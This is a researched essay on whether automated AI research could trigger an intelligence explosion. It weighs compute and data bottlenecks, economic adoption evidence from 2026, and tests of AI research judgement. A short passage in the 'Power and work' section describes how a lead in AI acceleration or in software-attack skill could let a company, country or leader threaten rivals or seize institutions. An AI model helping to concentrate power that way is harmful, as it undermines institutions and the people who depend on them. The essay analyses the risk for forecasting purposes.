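Davidson had published his replies to the compute argument a few months earlier. He thinks estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide, partly because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. After talking to researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking time, he considers it implausible that progress would top out at less than ten times today's pace. Researchers could design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise all the software involved, whereas a washing-machine factory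 has few comparable options.

Davidson's most direct reply is that efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same number of chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better software doesn't allow more of those because companies use the same gains to train larger models. Davidson points out that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, and it did not. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu's result, but larger training runs may themselves have made existing methods more effective, which would have kept measured progress fast even as large experiments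 became scarce.

Davidson also expects companies to reorganise research around abundant AI labour. Over decades, businesses invent production methods that suit whatever is abundant, which may be why long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Fast-thinking AI might do the same for AI research in days or weeks. If one route to better AI needs too many chips, researchers can move to another, such as building better tools around a finished model. But researchers would have to find out which small experiments predict the results of large ones, and that takes some large experiments.

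He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects strong compute bottlenecks, but in February 2026 he gave a similar event about a 15% chance, which falls within that range.

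Even with unlimited chips, a company could not use unlimited researchers at once, because some discoveries have to come before others. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that most forecasts ignore this by assuming that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. The article still describes an explosion as probable once AI does the research, but it concludes that forecasts of the timing leave out an essential factor, which is how quickly technology improves our ability to use many researchers at once.

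### Improvements that work only at large scale

Researchers who estimate software progress usually assume that a better training method reduces the computing power needed by the same proportion for models of any size. If a method halves the computing power needed to train a small model, it should also halve the power needed to train a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption on language models and found that the reduction from the biggest improvements varies with model size.

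Researchers removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from the change of basic design, predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the actual combined gain was only 7.9 times because their effects partly overlapped. An earlier analysis of published models had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times.

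Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend continues to about 10^22 operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023 but far below the largest, the LSTM would need 352 times as much. A second change, in how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, also saves more at larger scales and contributes a further factor of 3.7.

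With the smaller improvements included, the reconstructed total gain is 3,360-fold, or nearly twelve doublings. Those two changes account for 88% of the doublings. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than chips improved in a decade.

Measured efficiency can therefore grow without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains ever larger transformers with the same recipe. Its efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage widens with size, but doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

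A software intelligence explosion is defined as happening on fixed hardware, so it could stall if better methods need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. If both are 10, capability is 100. If automated researchers then raise A to 1,000 and T stays at 10, capability is still 100. The better methods would not help until the company had more chips, which energy shortages, regulation or local opposition to data centres could delay.

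The real effect is surely milder. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that training efficiency doubled about every 7 months when computing power was growing, and would have doubled about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 operations. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the arrival of the transformer. Forethought, which has published much of the case for an explosion, concedes in a later article that halving the pace of progress would halve r, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. But Davidson and Houlden's estimate already includes part of that reduction. They cut r from 3 to 1.7 because larger hardware used to open up new, easy improvements, so halving their figure would count some of the reduction twice.

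The past pattern may also fail to hold. Companies may have found methods that suit large scales because they were planning to build that way. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that with a fixed stock of chips, companies might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do. The Forethought notes add that if each new scale makes new improvements possible, AI that starts doing research after another large increase in computing power might find far more of them than past rates suggest.

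The measurements also have weaknesses. Ho noted that an earlier version of the study extrapolated its results over about a 100,000-fold range of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two big changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in trend is 25% larger or smaller, but this doesn't test whether the trend continues. Their study also stops in 2023, before the large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Ho pointed out that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better training data might explain that, but the two changes can't, because they depend on scale.

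### Improvements that come from data

Forecasters often credit algorithms with any progress that computing power doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of this progress comes from better training data. He compares Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have nearly the same design, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from huge amounts of material written to teach mathematics, coding and other skills that benchmarks test. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and worked solutions, and build copies of websites and computer systems for models to practise in.

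Millidge calls his evidence "just vibes", but he proposed checking it by training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change matters more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a test of this kind in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Judged by scores on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests, newer data had cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

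The models in the test used at most 10^19 operations, and the ratio may be different for leading models. Careful selection of training data helps small models a lot because they have little capacity, whereas large models can be trained on mediocre text without much harm. Many design improvements were also meant to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a small test. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, against the usual estimate of about 3 times, so their experiment leaves much of the progress unexplained.

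If most progress does come from data, it could slow down for two reasons. First, the text collections in the experiment were mostly better selections from the same scrape of the web, and the gains from selection are limited. Second, the other data comes from human experts, whose work companies can't speed up by running more AI. Millidge thinks that writing out every human skill by hand would be slow and very expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. However, automated researchers could be good at choosing data. They would train a small model on each candidate collection, compare the results and keep the best collection. Patel and Han accept that automated research could make this much faster.

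Forethought's reply, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), accepts that a shortage of data would slow an explosion down. Once AI is better than the best people at AI research, it can't learn more from human examples and will have to produce better ones itself, which takes scarce computing power. AI will also invent methods that no textbook or tutorial covers. Current models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of pages about it, and they would understand a replacement less well.

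The article still predicts that progress will keep accelerating, because these handicaps would apply about equally at every stage. If successive steps would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months, making each one 50% longer gives 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so each step is still shorter than the last. That conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same. If producing good enough data became a third harder with each step, all three steps would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. Nobody has measured how this difficulty changes above human level.

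### Agents that find the easy improvements first

AI agents may also run out of improvements that they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

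where λ is the share within the robot's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and work five times as fast as people for the same money, so that λ = 0.6, h = 1 and a = 5. One unit of spending on agents leaves 40.4% of the apples, and a second leaves 40.0%, so the second unit is almost wasted. One unit spent on people leaves 36.8%, and two units leave 13.5%. The best plan is to spend a little on agents and then pay people to pick the rest. In this model, even if one agent can do the work of one researcher, two agents may not do the work of two. The argument for an explosion usually assumes that the work of AI researchers adds up.

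Public experiments from the first half of 2026 fit this picture fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on improving the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes, and about 20 of them helped, together cutting the training time by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but they were mostly adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, participants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a new method for adjusting the model's parameters, alone cut the time by 21% and is now widely used. Two of the contributions credited to AI cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

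In July 2026, METR measured the returns to spending in the same contest, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agent's first improvements cost much less, but after a few thousand dollars it had nearly stopped finding new ones. The agent's results came from a single run, and newer models have since appeared.

Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to find improvements that the previous one couldn't, so progress jumps and then agents add little until the next generation arrives. The jumps may be hard to see in the overall record, because companies release models often and because human discoveries create new easy improvements for agents to find. The process could still sustain itself if each generation improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it. That depends on how many improvements lie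 just beyond the current generation's reach, which can't be determined from a handful of contests on small models. Their theoretical model also leaves out that people, and perhaps better agents, can direct their search towards promising areas.

Agents may be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

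1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two processes each account for half the cost of computing and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55% of what it was, which raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8. A hundredfold improvement raises it by a factor of 1.98. The same arithmetic limits the gains from automating only part of researchers' work.

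There can also be a limit to how much a process can improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast, however well an agent rewrites it. Agents will probably help most where ideas take little compute to test, as when they make a finished model run faster. They will help less with new designs, which may need large training runs to test. Rapid progress in the easy parts would at first look like the start of an explosion, but it would become one only if AI also began to improve the parts that were limiting overall progress.

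### Experiments that could settle the question

AI companies could measure directly how far labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing what they achieve, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary only the amount of AI labour and keep the human teams the same. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

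The survey would probably reveal little about an explosion. In the production function above, doubling labour alone speeds up progress 1.46 times if the inputs are substitutes (σ = 2) and 1.33 times if they are complements (σ = 0.5), and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. With ten times the labour, the figures are 4.3 and 1.8, which a trial could distinguish. Companies can't hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but they can give some teams ten times as many agents while keeping the number of chips for experiments fixed.

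Testing whether improvements depend on scale would take much more computing power. Epoch AI's Ho suggests using larger models to repeat the experiments that remove one improvement at a time, and Patel and Han suggest the same for their comparison of data and designs. Testing an old method at the size of today's leading models would cost about as much as training a leading model, and nobody would want to use the resulting model.

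## The view that the wider world will change slowly

Shortages of chips and data, and the need for large experiments, would limit research inside AI companies. Even if automated researchers overcame those limits, people would still have to turn better models into products, learn to use them and reorganise their work around them. Some researchers expect these steps to take decades, however quickly the models improve.

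The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, of Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. The term doesn't imply small effects, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They call their view a median forecast and attach no probabilities to it.

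### From better models to changed work

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and they argue that each has its own speed limit. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, Narayanan divided the process into four stages and compared AI with electricity.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software engineering |
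|---|---|---|
| Methods | The principles of electromagnetism | Language models, which are improving rapidly |
| Products | Electrical appliances | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Factory owners replace steam power and change little else | Programmers move from casual experiments to more disciplined use of agents |
| Adaptation | Owners rebuild factories around the assembly line | Not yet begun; perhaps each team will have its own custom software |

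The last stage took longest. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power and leaving the rest alone, which didn't work. Electricity can power machines wherever they are, so the large gains came from rearranging the whole factory. That approach took 40 years to develop. Factories also needed new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. Narayanan expects AI agents to disappoint companies that treat them as "drop-in" replacements for employees.

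Faster AI research shortens only the time it takes to develop a new capability, so Amdahl's law also limits how much it can speed up change in the economy. Suppose a capability takes two years to develop, one to turn into a product, three to reach most of the firms that could use it, and twenty to change how those firms work, for a total of 26 years. If research becomes ten times as fast, the total falls to 24.2 years.

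However, the stages can overlap, and AI might also shorten some of the later ones. Many products are software, which coding agents can write. A new company can organise itself around AI from the start, whereas the factory owners already had buildings and machines. AI can also help to plan a reorganisation, which electricity couldn't do, so the history of electricity is a weak guide to how long reorganising around AI will take.

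Narayanan told the conference that his framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. But he doubts that any milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, because he thinks the bottlenecks are outside the laboratory.

In September 2026, commenting on a chart of how far Anthropic had automated its own work, Narayanan pointed to what had already happened in software. Many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. They ship products moderately faster and still need engineers, and it remains unclear whether users are better off. He expects other office work to go the same way, with AI doing every task that people can specify and people doing the work that connects those tasks, which is hard to describe but still necessary. He also notes that individual scientists have become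 more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen the slowdown if researchers who use similar models come up with similar ideas.

The software precedent covers only about a year, in which AI systems wrote code while people made most of the decisions. It is weak evidence of what would happen if AI could also do the work that connects the tasks.

Critics also dispute the comparison with earlier technologies. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI normal. A technology that eventually automates most research could start as slowly as one that never does.

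The theory also doesn't depend on AI models being weak. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that readers persuaded by that disappointment might not have understood the thesis. The theory is compatible with both weak and strong models, so progress on benchmarks can't test it. Testing it requires looking at what happens between a model's improvement and its effects.

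### Narrow and broad capabilities

Slow adoption is one reason AI might advance rapidly while the economy doesn't. Another is that AI might get much better at improving AI but only a little better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues' model of recursive self-improvement allows for this by separating two kinds of AI capability that simpler models represent with one number. Narrow capability is skill at finding better algorithms, and broad capability is skill at work that raises economic output. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability helps find the next algorithm.

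Algorithmic efficiency can therefore accelerate even if the models are useless for anything else, as long as the feedback through narrow capability is strong enough. For broad capability to accelerate too, the feedback must also make up for any weakening of the link between better algorithms and broad capability. This requires the total strength of the feedback, plus the rate at which that link strengthens as efficiency grows (negative if it weakens), to exceed one.

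Suppose, for illustration, that the feedback has a strength of 1.2 and the link weakens at a rate of 0.3. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15%, but a further 1% gain in efficiency then adds about 19% less to broad capability than it did before the doubling. After ten doublings, engineers inside the company would see efficiency growing four times as fast as at the start, while customers would see broad capability growing half as fast.

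A lack of data might weaken the link. More computing power and better algorithms may be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, where a program can score every attempt. Computers already beat people at many such well-defined problems. But other practical work may need data that companies don't have and can't easily produce.

There is little direct evidence on whether the link is weakening. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the corresponding effect for the Epoch Capabilities Index is close to zero, because scores on the index have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But benchmarks tend to test work that is easy to score, so the index might not show a slowdown in other work.

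Cunningham and colleagues also describe the clean split as a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably cover most work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and so would have some economic effect. A system working only to raise benchmark scores might also discover how models can learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while in use. Either discovery could quickly make the narrow progress broad.

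### Mathematics and the economy in 2026

The events of 2026 look much like a narrow acceleration. AI systems solved a series of long-open mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues, cites that result as an example of AI speeding up research, but finds only small effects on national productivity and employment. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, although use is growing rapidly. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI.

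In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated how much the construction of data centres had added to the US economy. He used the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate the past two years with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been, because roughly three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. The gain was about 0.6% when he included the accompanying stock market boom, which made people richer and led them to spend more.

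These figures measure only the effect of spending and share prices, though people sometimes take them for the economic value of AI. The 0.3% would be the same if the finished data centres stood idle. Furman left any productivity gains out of the simulation. He believes these gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

*Firm data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 5,000 executives, comes closer to measuring what AI does for its users. As Cunningham and colleagues report, nine in ten executives said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it on average to raise productivity by 1.4%, which is less than half a percent a year, and output by 0.8%. If productivity here means output per worker, they expected to employ about 0.6% fewer people.

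Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, is more optimistic about the national figures. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he puts US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. He argues that firms first spend years reorganising, which lowers measured productivity, and that the United States is now leaving this phase and starting to benefit. His argument resembles Narayanan's account of electricity, but with a much shorter delay.

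The Decoder objects that spending on data centres might explain the growth. Furman estimates that all the construction since mid-2024 had added only about 0.3% to GDP, which makes that unlikely, since productivity growth in 2025 alone was 1.3 percentage points above average. A more serious objection, raised in the Federal Reserve paper, is that most of the improvement began too early for generative AI to have caused it. Brynjolfsson himself says the data are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters. He also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

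The economic evidence so far favours slow change, but only weakly. Most of the Federal Reserve analysis dates from June 2026, and the executives described a period when models were much less capable. Even someone who expected an explosion in AI research would not have expected large effects on GDP before AI could do most of that research. GDP also misses some of the value of free or cheap services. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots, and the answers imply benefits well above the companies' revenues. The mathematical results are also weak evidence either way, because a new theorem would take years to affect the economy even if every firm were eager to use AI.

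### How revenue could feed the acceleration

Economists have also described how AI and the wider economy could speed each other up. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to make still better models. This loop works even if algorithms never improve, and it can operate within a single company long before national statistics show any change. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that AI companies already benefit from it.

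AI progress can speed itself up through three channels. First, AI improves the algorithms behind the next AI. Second, revenue from AI pays for training compute and data. Third, that revenue pays for the chips that run AI researchers and their experiments. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the three channels add up to more than one. If the first had a strength of 0.8, which is too weak on its own, the other two would need to add just over 0.2. But if better AI brought in no extra money, both would be zero. Slow change outside AI companies could therefore weaken the acceleration inside them by limiting their revenue.

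AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, by the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but outside investors who expect future revenue still fund most of their spending. That lets companies buy chips before the economy has changed, but leaves them exposed if investors lose patience. By Furman's count, spending on data centres and their equipment has already reached about 2.5% of US GDP. If it doubled every year and the economy didn't grow, it would reach 20% in three years. Chips get cheaper, so computing power can grow faster than spending, but spending can't outgrow the economy for long. To keep increasing their chip purchases at the present pace, AI companies would eventually need AI to make the whole economy larger.

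*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy, including software research, hardware research and the production of ordinary goods. (Basil Halperin also helped develop the model of narrow and broad capabilities.) In an ordinary economy, people can save and invest to build more machines, but they can't quickly produce more workers. Once AI does some of the work, they can also invest in AI workers. Those workers raise output, which pays for more of them, and they help improve the software and chips they run on.

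Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In money terms, each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. This depends on labour's share of national income, how quickly the returns to research diminish in each field, and the share of tasks that AI performs.

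In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the paper, Davidson and colleagues calculate that the threshold is only 13% of tasks automated in every sector. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. In another simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Since infinite output is impossible, some assumption of the model must fail before then.

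The assumption most likely to fail is the one about how well one task can make up for another. The main results use an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which is the dividing line between substitutes and complements. Suppose AI takes over 13% of all tasks and does a thousand times as much of that work as people did, while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, output rises about 2.5-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by only 15%, because the other 87% of tasks limit output. For example, a court with the same number of judges could make little use of a thousand times as many legal documents.

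Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to keep shrinking the part of the economy that holds back the rest. The disagreement is then about the speed of automation, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be delayed. The two sides are also closer than the word "explosive" suggests, because Davidson and colleagues note that just above the threshold for explosive growth, it might take many decades for growth to become spectacular.

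The six-year result depends on automation spreading beyond software. Chips are the most important case, because hardware research has historically run into diminishing returns more slowly than other fields. Automating a task in hardware therefore does several times as much to bring explosive growth closer as automating one in the production of ordinary goods. Much of chip design happens on computers, so AI could take over some of it without robots. But AI would need robots to build chip plants and to do construction, farming and most manufacturing.

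Technologists have been too optimistic about robots before. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk recalls someone now famous in Silicon Valley predicting at a 2017 meeting that robots would be building skyscrapers within eighteen months. The prediction illustrates why economists treat the speed of automation as an open question, though one bad forecast doesn't show what better AI could do for robotics.

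### Power and work

AI could transform some people's lives without having much effect on GDP. Finding flaws in software is a narrow skill in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, because an attack either works or doesn't. A government or company with a large lead in that skill alone could threaten its rivals' computer systems, even if most offices and factories carried on as before.

Acceleration would also widen the gaps between competitors. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and both will progress ten times as fast once they reach a certain level. By the time the second company gets there, the first has made five years of progress at the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power between companies or countries, and that political leaders might use a temporary advantage to take control of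 institutions. The gap would shrink if the acceleration faded soon after it began, because the second company would catch up while the first was slowing.

For workers, the speed of the change may matter as much as its eventual size. If careers last forty years, about 2.5% of the people in an occupation retire each year. The occupation could then shrink by 30% over twelve years without anyone losing a job, though employers would have to stop hiring young people into it. If it shrank by 30% in three years, more than a fifth of its workers would have to leave before retiring. Some economists argue that the surge of Chinese imports into the United States in the 2000s did lasting damage to many manufacturing towns partly because it came so quickly. Courts, regulators and legislatures might also fall behind rapid change, because their procedures depend on having time to deliberate.

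Any effects on jobs so far seem to fall mainly on people at the start of their careers. Carollo and colleagues find some evidence of harm to these workers and to a few narrow occupations, and they expect most of the change to come later. Brynjolfsson found that new hires fell about 16% in sectors related to AI, according to The Decoder, but technology companies had overhired in earlier years and were cutting costs anyway. Narayanan also expects jobs to change radically. He disagrees with people who expect fast change mainly about how long workers will have to adjust, and he thinks more and more of their work will be controlling AI.

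### Observations that would separate the two

GDP is a poor test in the short run, because it rises with the construction of data centres whether or not anyone uses them well. Comparing firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that don't would be a better test. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that link the use of AI on particular tasks to the output of firms and industries. With several years of such data, researchers could see whether each improvement in models adds more or less to output than the last.

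A cheaper test would be to repeat the executive survey. If most executives still report no effect in 2029, after several more generations of models, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades will look much stronger. If they report gains of 10% or more, several times what they expected, the estimate will be hard to defend.

Software should be an early test, since it adopted AI before most other industries. Narayanan says that even there adaptation has not really begun, and speculates that it might eventually move software development from software companies to the firms that use the programs. If that happened within five years, the 40 years that factories needed would no longer be a useful guide, at least for industries without much physical equipment. If software companies look much the same in five years, even though AI writes nearly all their code, other industries will probably take even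 longer to change.

If AI companies' share prices fell, their accounts could show whether the economic loop works without investors' optimism. Companies that could still expand their computing power out of revenue would have customers who already find AI valuable enough to pay for its growth. If they had to cut back, their earlier growth would have depended largely on investors' expectations.

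## Whether AI that writes code can also direct research

The first disagreement is over whether research judgement improves along with coding skill. The AI Futures Project calls this judgement "research taste" and treats it as a separate skill. If the two improve together, automated coding will soon lead to automated research. If judgement improves slowly, people will have to keep directing the work, and their capacity to do so will limit how much research can speed up.

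AI's research judgement may lag behind its coding ability because judgement takes longer to test. A computer can test a piece of code in seconds, which gives developers a huge supply of scored attempts to train on, but it may take months to find out whether a research question was a good one. Anthropic suggests that judgement may still be just another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

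### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude models make small decisions within a project. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. From these it took 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that sent the session off course. Anthropic showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

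The percentages make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% on weak moments and 20% on strong ones, AI would match people overall only if about two-thirds of researchers' steps were weak. The test works better as a comparison between models. All of them were tested on the same 129 moments, so the rise of 13 points in five months probably reflects a real improvement, although the judge was itself a Claude model.

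A model that loses most of these comparisons could still save researchers time. They could ask it for a second opinion before each big step and ignore the poor suggestions. But telling good suggestions from poor ones also takes judgement.

### Research with a score to raise

Claude agents have also run a whole project. In April 2026 Anthropic gave them the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. If the gap ran from 60 to 80 points on a test, the humans' result would bring the strong model to 64.6 points and the agents' result would bring it to 79.4.

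The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. If the two researchers worked forty-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many working hours, so the result doesn't show that an agent gets more done per hour than a researcher. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Jack Clark, who also co-wrote Anthropic's account, adds in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that a researcher gave the agents a direction to start from. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

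*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) is designed to measure judgement separately from coding skill. It sets eight open-ended tasks typical of leading AI research. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model. Sherburn compares how much experiment compute the model and a human expert need to reach the same score. A model that needs half as much as the expert has a multiplier of 2. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two for each task, and only the best expert attempt on each task counted.

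The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 43% as much computing power as the experts. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs. The 95% interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above 1. This is the best evidence so far that AI can match experts in at least one part of research judgement, designing and interpreting experiments on a problem that someone else has chosen.

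How fast that skill is improving depends on the measure. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The two measures can diverge when extra computing power no longer raises an expert's score much, because a slightly higher score then counts as a large saving in compute.

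The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, allows a comparison with nearly two years of human work. In April, METR (2026) classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. It rated each idea as "shallow" (such as changing a setting or upgrading a library), "moderate", "deep" or "breakthrough", and noted whether the contributor had imported the idea from elsewhere, adapted it or invented it.

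AI agents are officially credited with four of the 77. METR rated all four as shallow to moderate, and all were imported or adapted ideas. This fits the theory that agents find only easy improvements, but four cases are too few to confirm it. If one in five human records were deep, four picked at random would include no deep ones 41% of the time. METR found that the agents' four looked much like recent human contributions. One of them also exposed a bug that people had missed for months, which made the compiled code ignore a setting.

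The four records provide little evidence of how well agents work alone. Each is also credited to a human, and nobody has disclosed how much those people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing power was used. The agents were also specialised systems that research teams had built for this kind of work, so a general coding assistant might do worse.

### Research without a score

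*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research whose success no program could measure. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI will change the world slowly, helped to lead the test, which the team called a shadow evaluation. The team gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, and the agents could not look up the answers because they weren't yet on the web. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing them for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

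One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

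The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They had few complaints about the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses also resembled the authors' own first ideas. The trouble came in deciding what to do with those ideas:

- **They gave up on good ideas too early.** The agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then dropped them when the results were poor. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
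- **They did not start again.** The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It never found a new one in the days that remained, and instead argued that no such detector could exist. One of the authors, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.
- **They answered criticism with caveats.** AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the authors later named. The agents narrowed their claims and added qualifications, but left the design of the research alone.
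- **They managed time, money and instructions badly.** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviewer had never accepted a draft. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

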